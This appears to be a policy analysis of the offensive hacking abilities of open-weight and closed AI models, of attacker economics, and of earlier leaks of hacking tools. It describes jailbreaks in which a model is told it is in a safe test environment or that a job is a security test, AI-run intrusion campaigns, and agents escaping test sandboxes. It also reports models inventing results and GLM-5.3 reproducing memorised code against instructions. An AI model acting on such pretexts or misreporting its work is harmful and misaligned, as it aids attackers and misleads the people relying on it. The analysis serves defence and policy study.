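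Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could be due to chance. On Anthropic's own, harder set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took control of the target program in 4 per cent, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and favours tighter control of such models, so it has some interest in an alarming result, but its figures agree with Z.ai's.

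Other testers differ on how far GLM-5.3 trails the frontier. CAISI estimated about four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The research group Epoch AI found a lag of six to seven months on its own index of hacking skill, Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

Part of this disagreement may arise because the frontier sometimes moves in leaps. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* describes Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol as very large leaps above the earlier trend. If an open model in August scored a little below Mythos Preview, from April, and well above the best closed model of February, its lag would be four months counting from the first closed model that beats it, or six months counting from the last one it beats. A small difference in score can also move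 a model from one side of a leap to the other.

| Tester | Open model | Test | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Models of January to September 2025 | Internal tests | 6–10 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | 4 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short tasks | 5 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Just under 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Combined hacking scale | 4 |
| Lyptus, in The Decoder | Leading open models | Time horizons | 5.7 |
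| CAISI, in The Straits Times | GLM-5.3 | CAISI's own assessment | About 4 |
| Epoch AI, in Barry | GLM-5.3 | Index of hacking skill | 6–7 |

It is unclear whether open models are further behind in hacking than in other fields. Epoch AI put the general lag at four months on average since January 2026, shorter than its figure for hacking. But the American institute CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind across several fields, longer than the five months AISI measured on hacking tasks.

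### DeepSeek against a restricted model

According to a summary of WIRED's report by the Romanian news agency Mediafax, the testing company Vals compared a DeepSeek model in November with GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which OpenAI offers only to approved customers. Vals built two simulated company networks. In the first, a model had to get in through the company's public website. In the second, it had to break into one company and use that foothold to reach another organisation.

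Overall, OpenAI's model met about 81 per cent of the objectives and DeepSeek's met 73 per cent. The gap was wider in the second scenario, where OpenAI's model met 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's met 21. If the overall figures are plain averages of the two scenarios, DeepSeek's model must have done slightly better in the first, at about 78 per cent to 75. This fits Mediafax's statement that DeepSeek's model sometimes came out slightly ahead.

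An attempt with DeepSeek cost $2 to $3, while one with GPT-6 Sol cost $17 to $46. Rayan Krishnan, who runs Vals, thinks the low prices also help companies that want to test their own systems.

The result can't be expressed as a time lag, because Vals compared models available at the same time and didn't look for an older closed model that matched DeepSeek. Two simulated networks are a small sample, and GPT-6 Sol is not one of the two models that solved AISI's hardest range.

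### Why the results differ

Writing an exploit and attacking a network are different kinds of work. To exploit a V8 flaw, a model has to analyze one program in depth, and it can retry until the exploit works. The Last Ones is a long series of smaller tasks on a network whose designers left a route to the goal. K3 completed that route in one of ten tries but could not build a complete V8 exploit. GLM-5.3 was close to Mythos Preview at V8 exploits but completed only 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks in Irregular's tests. GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical set.

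The token limit also affects the results. Lyptus found that one closed model's time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours with a limit of ten million tokens instead of two million. A limit affects a comparison most when one model benefits more than the other from extra tokens. AISI checked for this by repeating its short tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens, and GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro still matched the same closed models.

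The same number of tokens costs different amounts on different models, though. In *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026), Albert Ziegler, head of AI at the security testing company XBOW, said that cheap models can now overtake expensive ones if they get more time. He said this didn't work six months earlier, because an open model on a long job "would just get lost".

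If a cheap model succeeds in one run out of ten, 22 independent runs give it a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. At DeepSeek's prices in the Vals test, those runs would cost $44 to $66, about as much as one or two of the most expensive GPT-6 Sol runs. An attacker can develop exploits this way on their own computer without anyone seeing the failures. Repeated attempts work less well against a live network, where failed break-ins would probably alert someone.

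The Last Ones has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so K3's 1 in 10 and the closed models' 6 or 7 in 10 don't reflect the effect of being detected. Real defenders would probably hurt the less reliable model more, so K3's lag behind the closed models may be longer against a well-watched company than in the simulation. Nobody has published a test of this.

Testers also differ in how hard they try to get the best out of a model. AISI did no special tuning for the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. When CAISI gave GLM-5.2 mathematics problems without the wording Z.ai recommends, the model scored 5 to 10 per cent lower.

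Some scores are probably too high because the models have seen the material before. The company Irregular hid flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that code the model reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs the company examined. A model that remembers the clean version of a program can find a planted flaw by comparing the two versions, but this won't help it find a flaw that was always there. The model repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when Irregular told it not to.

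Irregular has seen closed models use memorised code too, so the effect may partly cancel out when open and closed models are compared. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 general benchmarks and found that open models were 8 to 10 months behind on private tests but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or not, so ExploitBench and CyberGym results may somewhat overstate GLM-5.3's ability.

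Exploits against real software are better evidence. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 could turn public security fixes for Firefox into working exploits before users had received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. In an Anthropic test, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two known flaws, one of them recently disclosed in Chrome, into a working exploit in eight hours for $20.40, with 20 minutes of human attention.

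### The software around the model

A model needs a program, often called a harness or scaffold, to carry out an attack. The harness passes the model information, runs its commands, checks the results and lets it try again. Test scores therefore measure the combined performance of the model and its harness.

In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) separated the model's contribution from that of the system around it, using an open-weight model with only 1.2 billion weights. They planted nine weaknesses in a program. Their full system added software that searched the code for suspicious patterns, a hand-made collection of exploits, and a tool that reports memory errors while a program runs. With these additions, the model found all nine weaknesses. Without the hand-made parts, it produced a crash for none of them and pointed to the right line of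 code for two.

They conclude that restricting access to a strong model is necessary but not enough, since an attacker can get part of the ability from the harness. They cite work by other researchers in which the same model passed about 20 to 80 per cent of the tasks in an 89-task benchmark, depending on the harness. The same researchers ran an open-weight model against a widely used browser for a week on 192 processors, and it found ten previously unknown flaws, all of which the browser's maker confirmed.

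Johnson describes an Anthropic experiment on 15 open-source projects that supports the same conclusion. Agents working separately found 21 flaws, and agents that shared information found 266. The second group used about four times as many tokens but still found about three times as many flaws per token.

Riegler and colleagues cite the June 2026 withdrawal of Anthropic's two strongest models as an example of a policy aimed only at the model. Anthropic said the method that prompted the withdrawal amounted to asking a model to read some code and fix its flaws. It added that the flaws were fairly simple and that other public models could find them too. If so, the withdrawal did little to hinder an attacker who had another model and a decent harness.

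The nine-flaw experiment isn't enough to support the whole argument. The flaws were planted in a single target, and the hand-made parts of the harness contained much of the knowledge needed to find them. The experiment shows that a model's test score can reflect work done by its harness, but it doesn't show that a small model in a good harness can match a frontier model on a problem nobody has prepared for.

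The choice of model still seems to matter a great deal against hard, unfamiliar targets. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved AISI's hardest range, but GPT-6 Astra did. Restricting the strongest models therefore probably delays the most difficult attacks but does much less against attacks that use well-understood kinds of flaw.

### The next level to reach

That range, Zero Energy, is the current target for open models. When AISI published its results in December, it said the successful models had formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. According to Help Net Security, none of the institute's earlier ranges had produced this kind of behaviour. Models may not be able to learn it just by practising on known kinds of exploit.

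GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 73 million tokens for this. K3 usually failed on The Last Ones, a far easier network, with a budget of 100 million, so a bigger budget alone would probably not close the gap. The older GPT-6 Astra was slower and more expensive than GPT-6.2 Astra, with a median of 42.6 hours and $429 per solve.

Because the range is simplified, the result is limited evidence about real companies, but testing an open model on the same network could still give a fair comparison.

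The NCSC expects open models to match Astra during 2027, based on a lag of four to six months. It may well be right, but a few past lags are weak evidence of how long the next one will be.

The frontier doesn't advance evenly. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the time horizons of frontier models on hacking tasks were doubling every 4.7 months, down from its estimate of eight months the previous November. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports, and AISI could not tell whether this was a single jump or a new pace. In July AISI said its lag estimate didn't predict whether open models would repeat those jumps. By August GLM-5.3 had come close to repeating Mythos Preview's jump, at least for exploits. Astra was then another "significant increase" over GPT-5.6 Sol, according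 to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

A given lag means a bigger gap in ability when progress is faster. If time horizons double every *d* months and open models are *L* months behind, the closed models' horizon is 2^(*L*/*d*) times as long. With a six-month lag, the ratio is about 1.7 when horizons double every eight months and about 2.4 when they double every 4.7 months.

The lag also grows between releases. An open model may be four months behind on the day it comes out. If no better one appears in the next four months, the best freely available ability is then eight months old. Most estimates are of the gap on release day, when it is smallest, and are based on a few models from a few companies.

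Those companies decide whether to publish their models at all. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for only two weeks, but it or another developer could hold back a stronger model for much longer, or sell it only as a service. The lag would also look shorter if a tester counted from a closed model's general release instead of an earlier restricted release, like that of Mythos Preview. Alex Zenla, co-founder of the security company Edera, warns that American companies may have stronger models that they have not released, in which case the frontier is further ahead than these tests can show.

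Tests can also become too easy to measure the lag. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks in AISI's short-task suite, even with a limit on tokens. Once open models do the same, that suite will show no lag, even if they remain far behind on harder work.

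## What do attackers gain and lose when no vendor is watching?

Attackers who run their own model gain one that refuses few requests and that nobody can take away. But they have to find computers to run it on, keep the tools working and do without the strongest closed models. Some attackers whom investigators observed in the autumn of 2026 instead used cheap, resold or stolen access to models on other people's computers, mostly to attack weaknesses that didn't require a strong model.

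### What a vendor can see

In the best-documented success of vendor monitoring, Anthropic detected a 2025 spying campaign against about thirty organisations. The attackers had built software around the company's coding agent, Claude Code. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the agent explored networks, found and exploited flaws, collected logins, moved from machine to machine, sorted the stolen data and wrote up what it had done. People stepped in only at a few decision points.

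All of this passed through Anthropic's computers, so the company had a record of it. The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack* reports that Anthropic then banned the accounts, notified the affected organisations, shared its findings with government agencies and other companies, and added new filters to catch similar misuse.

The notifications to targets are probably the hardest part to replace. When attackers run a model on a private machine, no company has a record that connects all thirty targets, so each target has to find the intruder in its own logs.

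But some of the break-ins had already succeeded, so the monitoring limited the campaign without preventing it. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic calls its safeguards "generally effective" and concedes that criminals keep looking for ways around them.

Such campaigns are also getting harder to recognise. When Anthropic later scored the misuse it had found, it gave this campaign the maximum risk score of 100, although the attackers used only about as many techniques as people it rated medium risk. The campaign scored higher because the attackers had built software that made the agent chain the steps together. A vendor that judges customers by their requests would therefore underrate the most dangerous ones.

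A second case went worse for the vendors. A single hacker used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 in partly automated attacks on at least 14 companies, according to Lawfare. Security researchers at OALABS reconstructed the attacks from the hacker's working files, which someone had copied from a hijacked computer the hacker was using as a base. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could see the requests sent to the other, so neither could see the whole operation.

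This blind spot also limits what the public knows about attacks. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* notes that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, and that sophisticated attackers may choose open ones to avoid being monitored. Its data therefore probably understate what the most capable attackers are doing. Vendors supplied much of the early evidence about AI-assisted attacks, so the lack of equally detailed accounts of attacks with open models is weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

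### What attackers gain

An attacker with a downloaded model can plan around it, because the copy will work the same way next year. Zhang (2026) points out in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that the attacker can also train new harmful skills into it.

Many attackers may not need to remove a model's refusals. When UK AISI / CAISI tested Kimi K3, its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to write exploits or attack a simulated network. This was only one model in a test, and we can't tell from it how much more a closed model would have refused, because the closed models' filters were off.

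The FBI has some evidence from real attacks, much of it about Artex, a free program that uses several AI agents to try to break into a network. Its developer, a Chinese security engineer, published it in August 2026 as a tool for testing one's own defences. Artex has no model of its own, so its user has to connect one. The FBI analysed copies of Artex that attackers controlled and found that these copies mostly used DeepSeek's Flash models, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026). The FBI said this was because the models were capable enough, were fairly cheap, and showed no "observable guardrails" when the attacker presented the job as a security test.

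The 2025 spies told Claude much the same lie, and it worked there too. In that case, though, Anthropic could later look at the whole pattern of requests and decide that no honest tester would behave like that.

Refusals in an open model can also weaken slowly and then fail suddenly. Mindgard spent a week on an exercise in which it got an earlier Kimi model to drop its restrictions. CBS News reports that the company began by convincing the model that it was in a safe test environment. After that, the model kept producing dangerous material without further prompting and set up an assistant with even fewer limits than its own. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, says that breaking a model's restrictions is now common and relatively easy, and that every open-weight model has a version without refusals.

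If Garraghan is right, better refusal training would do little to hinder people who run such models themselves. It could still hinder those who use the same models through a hosting company, because they can't alter the weights. This group may be large, since running a big model privately is expensive.

### What attackers lose

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each, or 1.4 terabytes if compressed to half a byte each with some loss of quality. To run the model at a useful speed, a computer has to keep the weights in fast memory. This takes at least fifteen AI chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each, or at least eight for the compressed version, and the text the model is working on needs further memory. By comparison, the small model that Riegler and colleagues tested would fit on a phone.

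A criminal group could buy such a machine, but would rarely save money by doing so. Suppose the machine costs $300,000 and an attempt at a break-in through a hosted service costs $3, roughly what Vals paid for DeepSeek's model. The group would have to make 100,000 attempts to recover the machine's price, even with free electricity. Renting the chips is cheaper, but requires an account with the company that owns them.

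An attacker who wants to use a large model with complete privacy has to pay a lot for that privacy. A state agency can easily afford it. Others will be tempted to use someone else's computers, whose operator could in principle read their requests and close their account.

The FBI's finding about DeepSeek is evidence of which models attackers prefer, but it doesn't show that they ran those models privately. International Business Times UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks on Banks* (2026) describes Artex as connecting to outside services, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Some Artex attackers may have been using a vendor's service all along, and the vendor either didn't notice them or didn't act.

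Amazon found other attackers using stolen access to AI services. Its decoy systems, which imitate vulnerable computers to attract attackers, captured records from Artex agents between 3 October and 5 November. In the largest campaign, the agents searched for the keys customers use to pay for AI services, and the attackers used the stolen keys to run the agents that searched for more. This gave the attackers free computing, in effect paid for by the keys' owners, but each key worked only until its owner or the vendor cancelled it.

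Attackers without a vendor also have no one to maintain their tools. The developer of Artex withdrew it on 8 October, after reports of abuse, and denied responsibility for the crimes. By then other people had made copies, altered versions and a paid edition called Artex Pro. These remained available after the withdrawal, so users had to choose among copies from strangers. One copy contained a backdoor, a hidden way in for someone else, according to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026).

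Sellers of criminal tools also cheat their customers. Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* describes a study by the Russian security company Positive Technologies and a group at ITMO University. They examined the leaked source code of a service sold as a hacking AI with no restrictions. The service ran on an ordinary open model from the French company Mistral, which was instructed to act as an unrestricted AI and mostly retold public articles about security. The advertised network scanning and virus writing didn't exist. More than 4,000 people had registered and about 200 had paid. Access to services of this kind costs $60 to $700.

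The third burden is checking the model's output. In the 2025 campaign, Claude overstated its findings and invented some results, so the spies had to verify them by hand. A false report of a stolen password is quick to catch because the password either works or doesn't, but a false report of secret documents takes longer because somebody has to read them.

Even a low rate of false success reports adds up across many targets. Suppose an agent tries 1,000 networks, of which 20 have a weakness it can use. It gets into 18 of them and reports this correctly, but it also wrongly reports success in 5 per cent of the other 980, which is 49. Only 18 of the attacker's 67 reports, about 27 per cent, are then true. Attackers who rely on a vendor have this problem too, as the spies did with a closed model. But someone with a weaker model may get more false reports, and has no vendor to improve the model.

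The agents are also easy to notice. The NCSC described AI attacks as noisy in March 2026 and again in November. It also warned that future tools might be quieter if their developers prioritized stealth. For now, attackers who escape a vendor's monitoring may still be detected by their target, if the target monitors its own systems.

### What the NCSC and the FBI recorded

On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It said attackers were combining free attack tools, of which Artex was getting the most attention, with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The NCSC named five other such tools and expected them to come and go. The incidents included real intrusions and disruption to victims' operations, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp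 rise in AI-driven attacks*.

The agency had direct knowledge of these incidents, so the claim that attacks with such tools have risen is well founded. It is harder to say how much of the rise comes from open models, because Martin's article does not separate them from resold access, the only one of the two that vendors can act against. We also can't tell from the rise how many of the same attackers would have broken in with older tools.

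On 13 November, the FBI warned that attackers had used Artex since at least August, the month of its release, in industries from banking to health care. It said that some had gone from choosing a target to holding administrator-level access in under three hours, and that Artex lets people "with minimal technical expertise" attack many targets at once. Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprints the alert.

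Several large numbers in such reports measure different things. A tenant in the table is a customer's separate area within Microsoft 365, the online office service. Vapor Panda is the security company CrowdStrike's name for a Chinese hacking group. The last row comes from Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*.

| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves open |
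|---|---|---|
| About 67,000 people | South Koreans whose personal information attackers took from financial institutions, in a campaign that used Artex | How much of the work people did |
| More than 2,250 tenants | Tenants that attackers tried to sign in to after a compromise at the backup service ConnectWise | How many attempts worked |
| About 140 targets in 11 days | Breaches with Artex that CrowdStrike attributed to Vapor Panda | How many the group would have managed without AI |
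| More than 1,600 consoles | Artex control panels that researchers found open to the internet | How many belonged to criminals, and how many more sat on private networks |
| 8,105 computers | Machines on which the company Infrawatch found attack tools of this kind | How many belonged to lawful testers |

The second row shows how easily such a figure is overstated. The FBI described attempted sign-ins, but The Vanguard USA reported that the attackers had gained access to more than 2,250 tenants.

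Amazon's records are the most direct evidence of AI at work, because the agents' activity ended up on machines Amazon controlled. But Amazon couldn't verify what the agents reported doing elsewhere, according to International Business Times UK. Agents often invent results, so outsiders shouldn't count those reports as break-ins. Amazon also had only moderate confidence that several separate groups with links to China were responsible.

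On 5 December the FBI widened its warning from Artex to automated AI attacks in general. It had seen such campaigns against critical infrastructure, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. It named no victims or culprits and announced no arrests (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The same week, CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks with automated AI tools on federal, state and local bodies and infrastructure companies.

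The FBI suggested looking for signs of an AI agent such as sudden bursts of traffic, several accounts created within seconds, failed requests quickly retried in a new form, and the word "artex" in file names or in the label a program sends to a website. Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, adds that attackers may change the label to something reassuring, such as "security-scan". Most of these signs would also fit an ordinary script, so an investigator who has only the speed of the requests is inferring that an AI agent did the work. Finding the attacker's control panel would let the investigator say so with some confidence.

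The most serious suspicion has the least public evidence to support it. LB.ua's *ФБР попередило що хакери використовують штучний інтелект для автоматизації атак у США* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that American officials increasingly suspect hackers with links to China of using Artex against an unclassified CIA system for analysing public information, the FBI's database of warrants and background checks, and systems at the Department of Agriculture. The US agencies haven't officially confirmed China's involvement.

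Artex was also suspected in a series of American outages in mid-November that affected Microsoft 365, air traffic and several banks. Stanton (2026), in *What is ARTEX?*, found that officials had linked none of them to Artex and that technical faults explained several.

Reporting on Russia is less detailed. The NCSC has observed Russian hackers adapting and retraining open models for their intelligence needs instead of building models from scratch, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. This is good evidence that a hostile state finds open models worth the effort, and it supports the NCSC's 2025 prediction that most threat groups would repurpose other people's models. It doesn't show that a retrained model has broken into anything, and some of the retraining may be for other intelligence work, such as translating, sorting and summarising material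 that others have stolen.

Researchers cited by Kommersant reviewed 55 published cases of AI use in cyberattacks and found autonomous or almost autonomous action in only five. In the other 50, attackers used AI as a helper to gather information on targets, write malicious code, sort stolen data or extort money. The five included lawful searches for flaws and tests in which agents escaped their isolated environment, so criminals or spies carried out fewer than five. Published cases aren't a representative sample, and the count may already be out of date after the rise the NCSC saw in the autumn.

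### Whether attackers need a frontier model

The attacks the NCSC described in November exploited weak or default passwords, leaked logins, careless settings and poorly protected connections between programs. UA.News reports that the agency did not see attackers relying on known flaws that owners had failed to patch, so installing every software update would have done little to stop them. The NCSC thinks good basic security would have prevented nearly everything it saw.

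Such weaknesses let attackers in long before the agents arrived. In the year to August 2026, 88 per cent of incidents at large organisations began when attackers exploited an internet-facing application, sent phishing messages, misused a genuine account or broke in through a remote-access service, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. The first and last of these methods can involve new flaws as well as old ones, so the figure doesn't mean that 88 per cent of the attacks were simple.

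Zhang uses "marginal risk" to mean the danger a model adds beyond what people could already do without it. A frontier model's marginal risk is close to zero for a system with a default password, because a cheap model can try the password just as well. The marginal risk may be large for a well-defended network.

In an invented example, 150 of 1,000 organisations have a basic weakness. A cheap agent gets into 120 of those 150 and none of the others. A frontier model gets into all 150 and 85 of the other 850, for a total of 235. Keeping the frontier model from attackers therefore spares 115 organisations, but the cheap agent still gets into 120. A safeguard on the strongest model can be worth having and still do nothing for about half the organisations at risk.

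The real proportions are unknown. Woodward and Rogoyski think that AI helps attackers exploit existing gaps more widely but doesn't yet get them in where basic security is sound. This fits the campaigns investigators have described, with some exceptions. O'Brien (2026) reports in *‘It’s here’: Google issues dire warning after catching hackers using AI* that in May 2026 Google disrupted a criminal group's attempt to use AI to exploit a previously unknown flaw in another company's product. Google published few details, so it's hard to judge how much the AI contributed. The AISI test in which OpenAI's models broke into a hardened network also suggests that sound basic security may not be enough for long. According to Help Net Security, AISI didn't measure how much those models would help a human attacker, which is the more likely use.

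Attackers' gains from a strong model also depend on their skill. Lawfare judged that attackers couldn't simply ask an open-weight model to run a whole campaign, but that such models were speeding up experts' work, including the search for flaws. The FBI's account of Artex gives more weight to novices, who can now attack many targets at once. Both may be right, with novices reaching more targets and experts gaining time to work on the few that are well defended.

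The autumn's evidence comes mainly from attacks that somebody noticed, and the agents in them were noisy. A patient group using a strong model against a hardened target would make less noise and wait for a good time to attack. The NCSC's observation that attackers used only old weaknesses can't rule out such a group, but it does show that a great many attackers found enough to break into through old weaknesses.

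## What happened when hacking tools leaked before?

No frontier model's weights are known to have leaked, so evidence about what follows such a leak has to come from older hacking tools. Three of them spread in different ways: someone published exploits that an intelligence agency had kept secret, criminals pirated a product made for security testers, and an expensive kit for breaking into iPhones passed from one user to another.

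### The Shadow Brokers and WannaCry

On 14 April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers released a large set of tools for attacking Microsoft products, according to CISA's *Microsoft Addresses Shadow Brokers Exploits* (2017). The NSA had developed the best known of them, EternalBlue, according to Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026). EternalBlue attacked the part of Windows that shares files between computers, so malicious programs could use it to spread without anyone clicking on anything.

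Microsoft had fixed the flaw a month earlier, on 14 March. Engadget's *Microsoft says it already patched 'Shadow Brokers' NSA leaks* (2017) notes that the Shadow Brokers had listed their tools in January and that Microsoft, unusually, credited nobody with finding the flaw. One guess is that the NSA warned Microsoft once it knew what was about to leak, but a Microsoft spokesperson gave other possible reasons for the missing credit, such as a report from an employee.

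The leak posed little danger to anyone who kept their software up to date. Microsoft's *Protecting customers and evaluating risk* (2017) lists twelve of the exploits. Nine used flaws Microsoft had already fixed, one of them in 2008, and the other three didn't work on any product it still supported.

On 12 May, 28 days after the leak and 59 days after the fix, WannaCry began to spread using EternalBlue. WannaCry was ransomware, a program that locks a computer's files and demands payment. *Investigation* (2017), by Britain's National Audit Office, put the number of affected computers at more than 200,000 in at least 100 countries. The White House later put the total above 300,000 in 150 countries, blamed North Korea and said the attack had cost billions, according to MPR News' *U.S. says North Korea 'directly responsible' for 'WannaCry' ransomware attack* (2017).

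The attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital trusts in England's National Health Service (NHS), although the NHS was not a specific target. It locked 34 of those trusts out of their machines, and 595 family doctors' practices out of their computers. The other 46 trusts were also disrupted, some because they had switched off their own systems as a precaution and gone back to pen and paper. Officials identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the real total at more than 19,000. Five trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere.

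The NSA could not stop WannaCry, and Microsoft could only offer fixes. Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher, halted the attack that same evening by triggering a kill switch that WannaCry's author had built in. EternalBlue still worked on unpatched machines, though, and attackers linked to Russia later used it in the NotPetya attacks.

On the day of the outbreak, Microsoft also gave everyone a fix for Windows XP, Windows 8 and Windows Server 2003, which by then it supported only for customers with special contracts. Microsoft called this a "highly unusual step" in its *Customer Guidance for WannaCrypt attacks* (2017). In June it issued updates for the three remaining exploits on its list.

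Most of the infected machines in the NHS ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so unsupported software does not explain most of the infections there. The fix had been available since March, but the machines' owners had not installed it. NHS Digital, the health service's technology body, had sent out alerts in March and April, but it could not order hospitals to act on them. It had inspected the security of 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed. It also said that any of the infected organisations could have kept WannaCry out with properly managed firewalls, whether or not they had installed the fix.

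Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the theft to "the US military having some of its Tomahawk missiles stolen" (The Christian Science Monitor, *North Korea is blamed for global ransomware attack*). He argued that intelligence agencies should report flaws instead of hoarding them. The comparison is too mild in one way, because a thief can fire a stolen missile only once, while any number of people could copy EternalBlue.

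### Pirated copies of Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike resembles a vendor's AI model more closely than EternalBlue does, because it is a legal product with lawful customers. Security testers use it to imitate an intruder who is already inside a network, controlling captured machines and moving on to others. Raphael Mudge, an American programmer, released it in 2012. The company Fortra now sells it and checks who each buyer is first. Criminals use pirated copies, often of older versions, with the licence check removed.

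Cobalt Strike's spread can't be dated from a single leak. A gang that robbed banks was using it by 2016, four years after its release. The security company Proofpoint counted a 161 per cent rise in its use by attackers between 2019 and 2020. In 2023, Microsoft, Fortra and a health-sector security group told a New York court that ransomware relying on pirated copies was linked to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in more than 19 countries. The court let them disrupt the servers involved.

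Police followed in the last week of June 2024, with an operation led by Britain's National Crime Agency and coordinated by Europol, the EU's police agency. Investigators gave internet companies in 27 countries a list of 690 addresses where they had found criminal copies in use. By the end of the week, the companies had taken down 593 of the addresses.

Criminals can easily replace a server, though, and they still have the pirated program on their own disks. Fortra published better evidence about lasting effects in March 2025, when it reported that the number of unauthorised copies in use had fallen by 80 per cent over two years. It also said that copies now stayed online after detection for less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide.

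Fortra has an interest in reporting good news. Its figure covers two years of lawsuits and technical work as well as the police operation, so nobody can say how much that week in June achieved. Some criminals had also moved to other tools, such as the free program Sliver, which would lower the count without reducing crime. Still, a fall of that size is hard to explain without the takedowns.

They were possible because each captured machine reports to a control server, which investigators can often recognise by scanning the internet. Fortra could therefore find out where people were using its program, even though it couldn't get the program back.

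A maker may be able to disable its tools, at least on paper, and still not do so. Cellebrite, which sells equipment that police use to extract data from phones, announced in March 2021 that it would immediately stop selling to the Russian government. Three months later, Russian investigators used one of its devices on the iPhone of Andrey Pivovarov, an opposition politician in custody, according to SC Media's *Russia reportedly hacked dissident’s phone with Cellebrite tools after company cut ties* (2026), which describes research by the Citizen Lab. Cellebrite says that by then it could stop its devices from working or from getting updates. It is unclear why that didn't happen in this case.

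### Coruna

Coruna is a kit of 23 iPhone exploits arranged in five chains. Each chain gives an attacker control of a phone after it opens a web page. The kit works on versions of iOS released between September 2019 and December 2023. The Google Threat Intelligence Group watched it change hands during 2025 and described its path in *Coruna* (2026).

In February 2025 Google captured parts of an iPhone hacking kit used by a customer of a surveillance company. It named neither the customer nor the company, though such companies sell mainly to governments. That summer the same code turned up on hacked Ukrainian websites, which delivered it only to selected iPhone users in one area. Google suspected that Russian spies were responsible. By the end of the year, about ten months after Google first captured the code, criminals were using the kit on a very large set of fake Chinese finance websites,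 which attacked any vulnerable iPhone that visited, wherever its owner was.

The criminals probably didn't need to understand all of it. They attached their own program, which searched phones for cryptocurrency wallets and for phrases such as "bank account". Some of the notes in that program's code contained emojis and read as if an AI model had written them.

Google couldn't tell how the Coruna kit changed hands, but suspected a market in second-hand exploits. It is also uncertain who built it. Rocky Cole, co-founder of the phone security company iVerify, called American origin "a good bet, though certainly not a sure bet". *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a TechCrunch report in which two former employees of the defence contractor L3Harris said that its hacking division, Trenchant, had built at least part of the kit.

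Trenchant certainly lost other tools. Its former general manager, Peter Williams, stole eight exploit components over three years and sold them to a Russian broker for cryptocurrency. A judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison in February 2026. The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* does not mention Coruna, so the link between the two cases remains speculation. The contracts it describes included further payments for continuing support, so the broker evidently expected the stolen tools to need upkeep.

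iVerify estimated that Coruna had hit at least 42,000 devices, a "massive number" for iPhones, according to CyberScoop's *Possible U.S.-developed exploits linked to first known ‘mass’ iOS attack* (2026). The criminals placed it mostly on pornography and cryptocurrency sites, iVerify found. Their victims lost money, photographs and emails, and many probably never learned how.

Apple had already fixed the main flaws in newer versions of iOS by January 2024, more than a year before Google first saw the kit. Phones too old for those versions didn't get all of the fixes. Apple released four of them for the iPhone 6s, the iPhone 7 and other old devices on 11 March 2026, eight days after Google published its findings, according to Apple's *About the security content of iOS 15.8.7 and iPadOS 15.8.7* (2026). By then the fixes were between 25 and 32 months old. TidBITS (2026) charitably suggests that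 Apple may have delayed because it didn't realise outsiders knew of the flaws, since its own staff had found two of the four.

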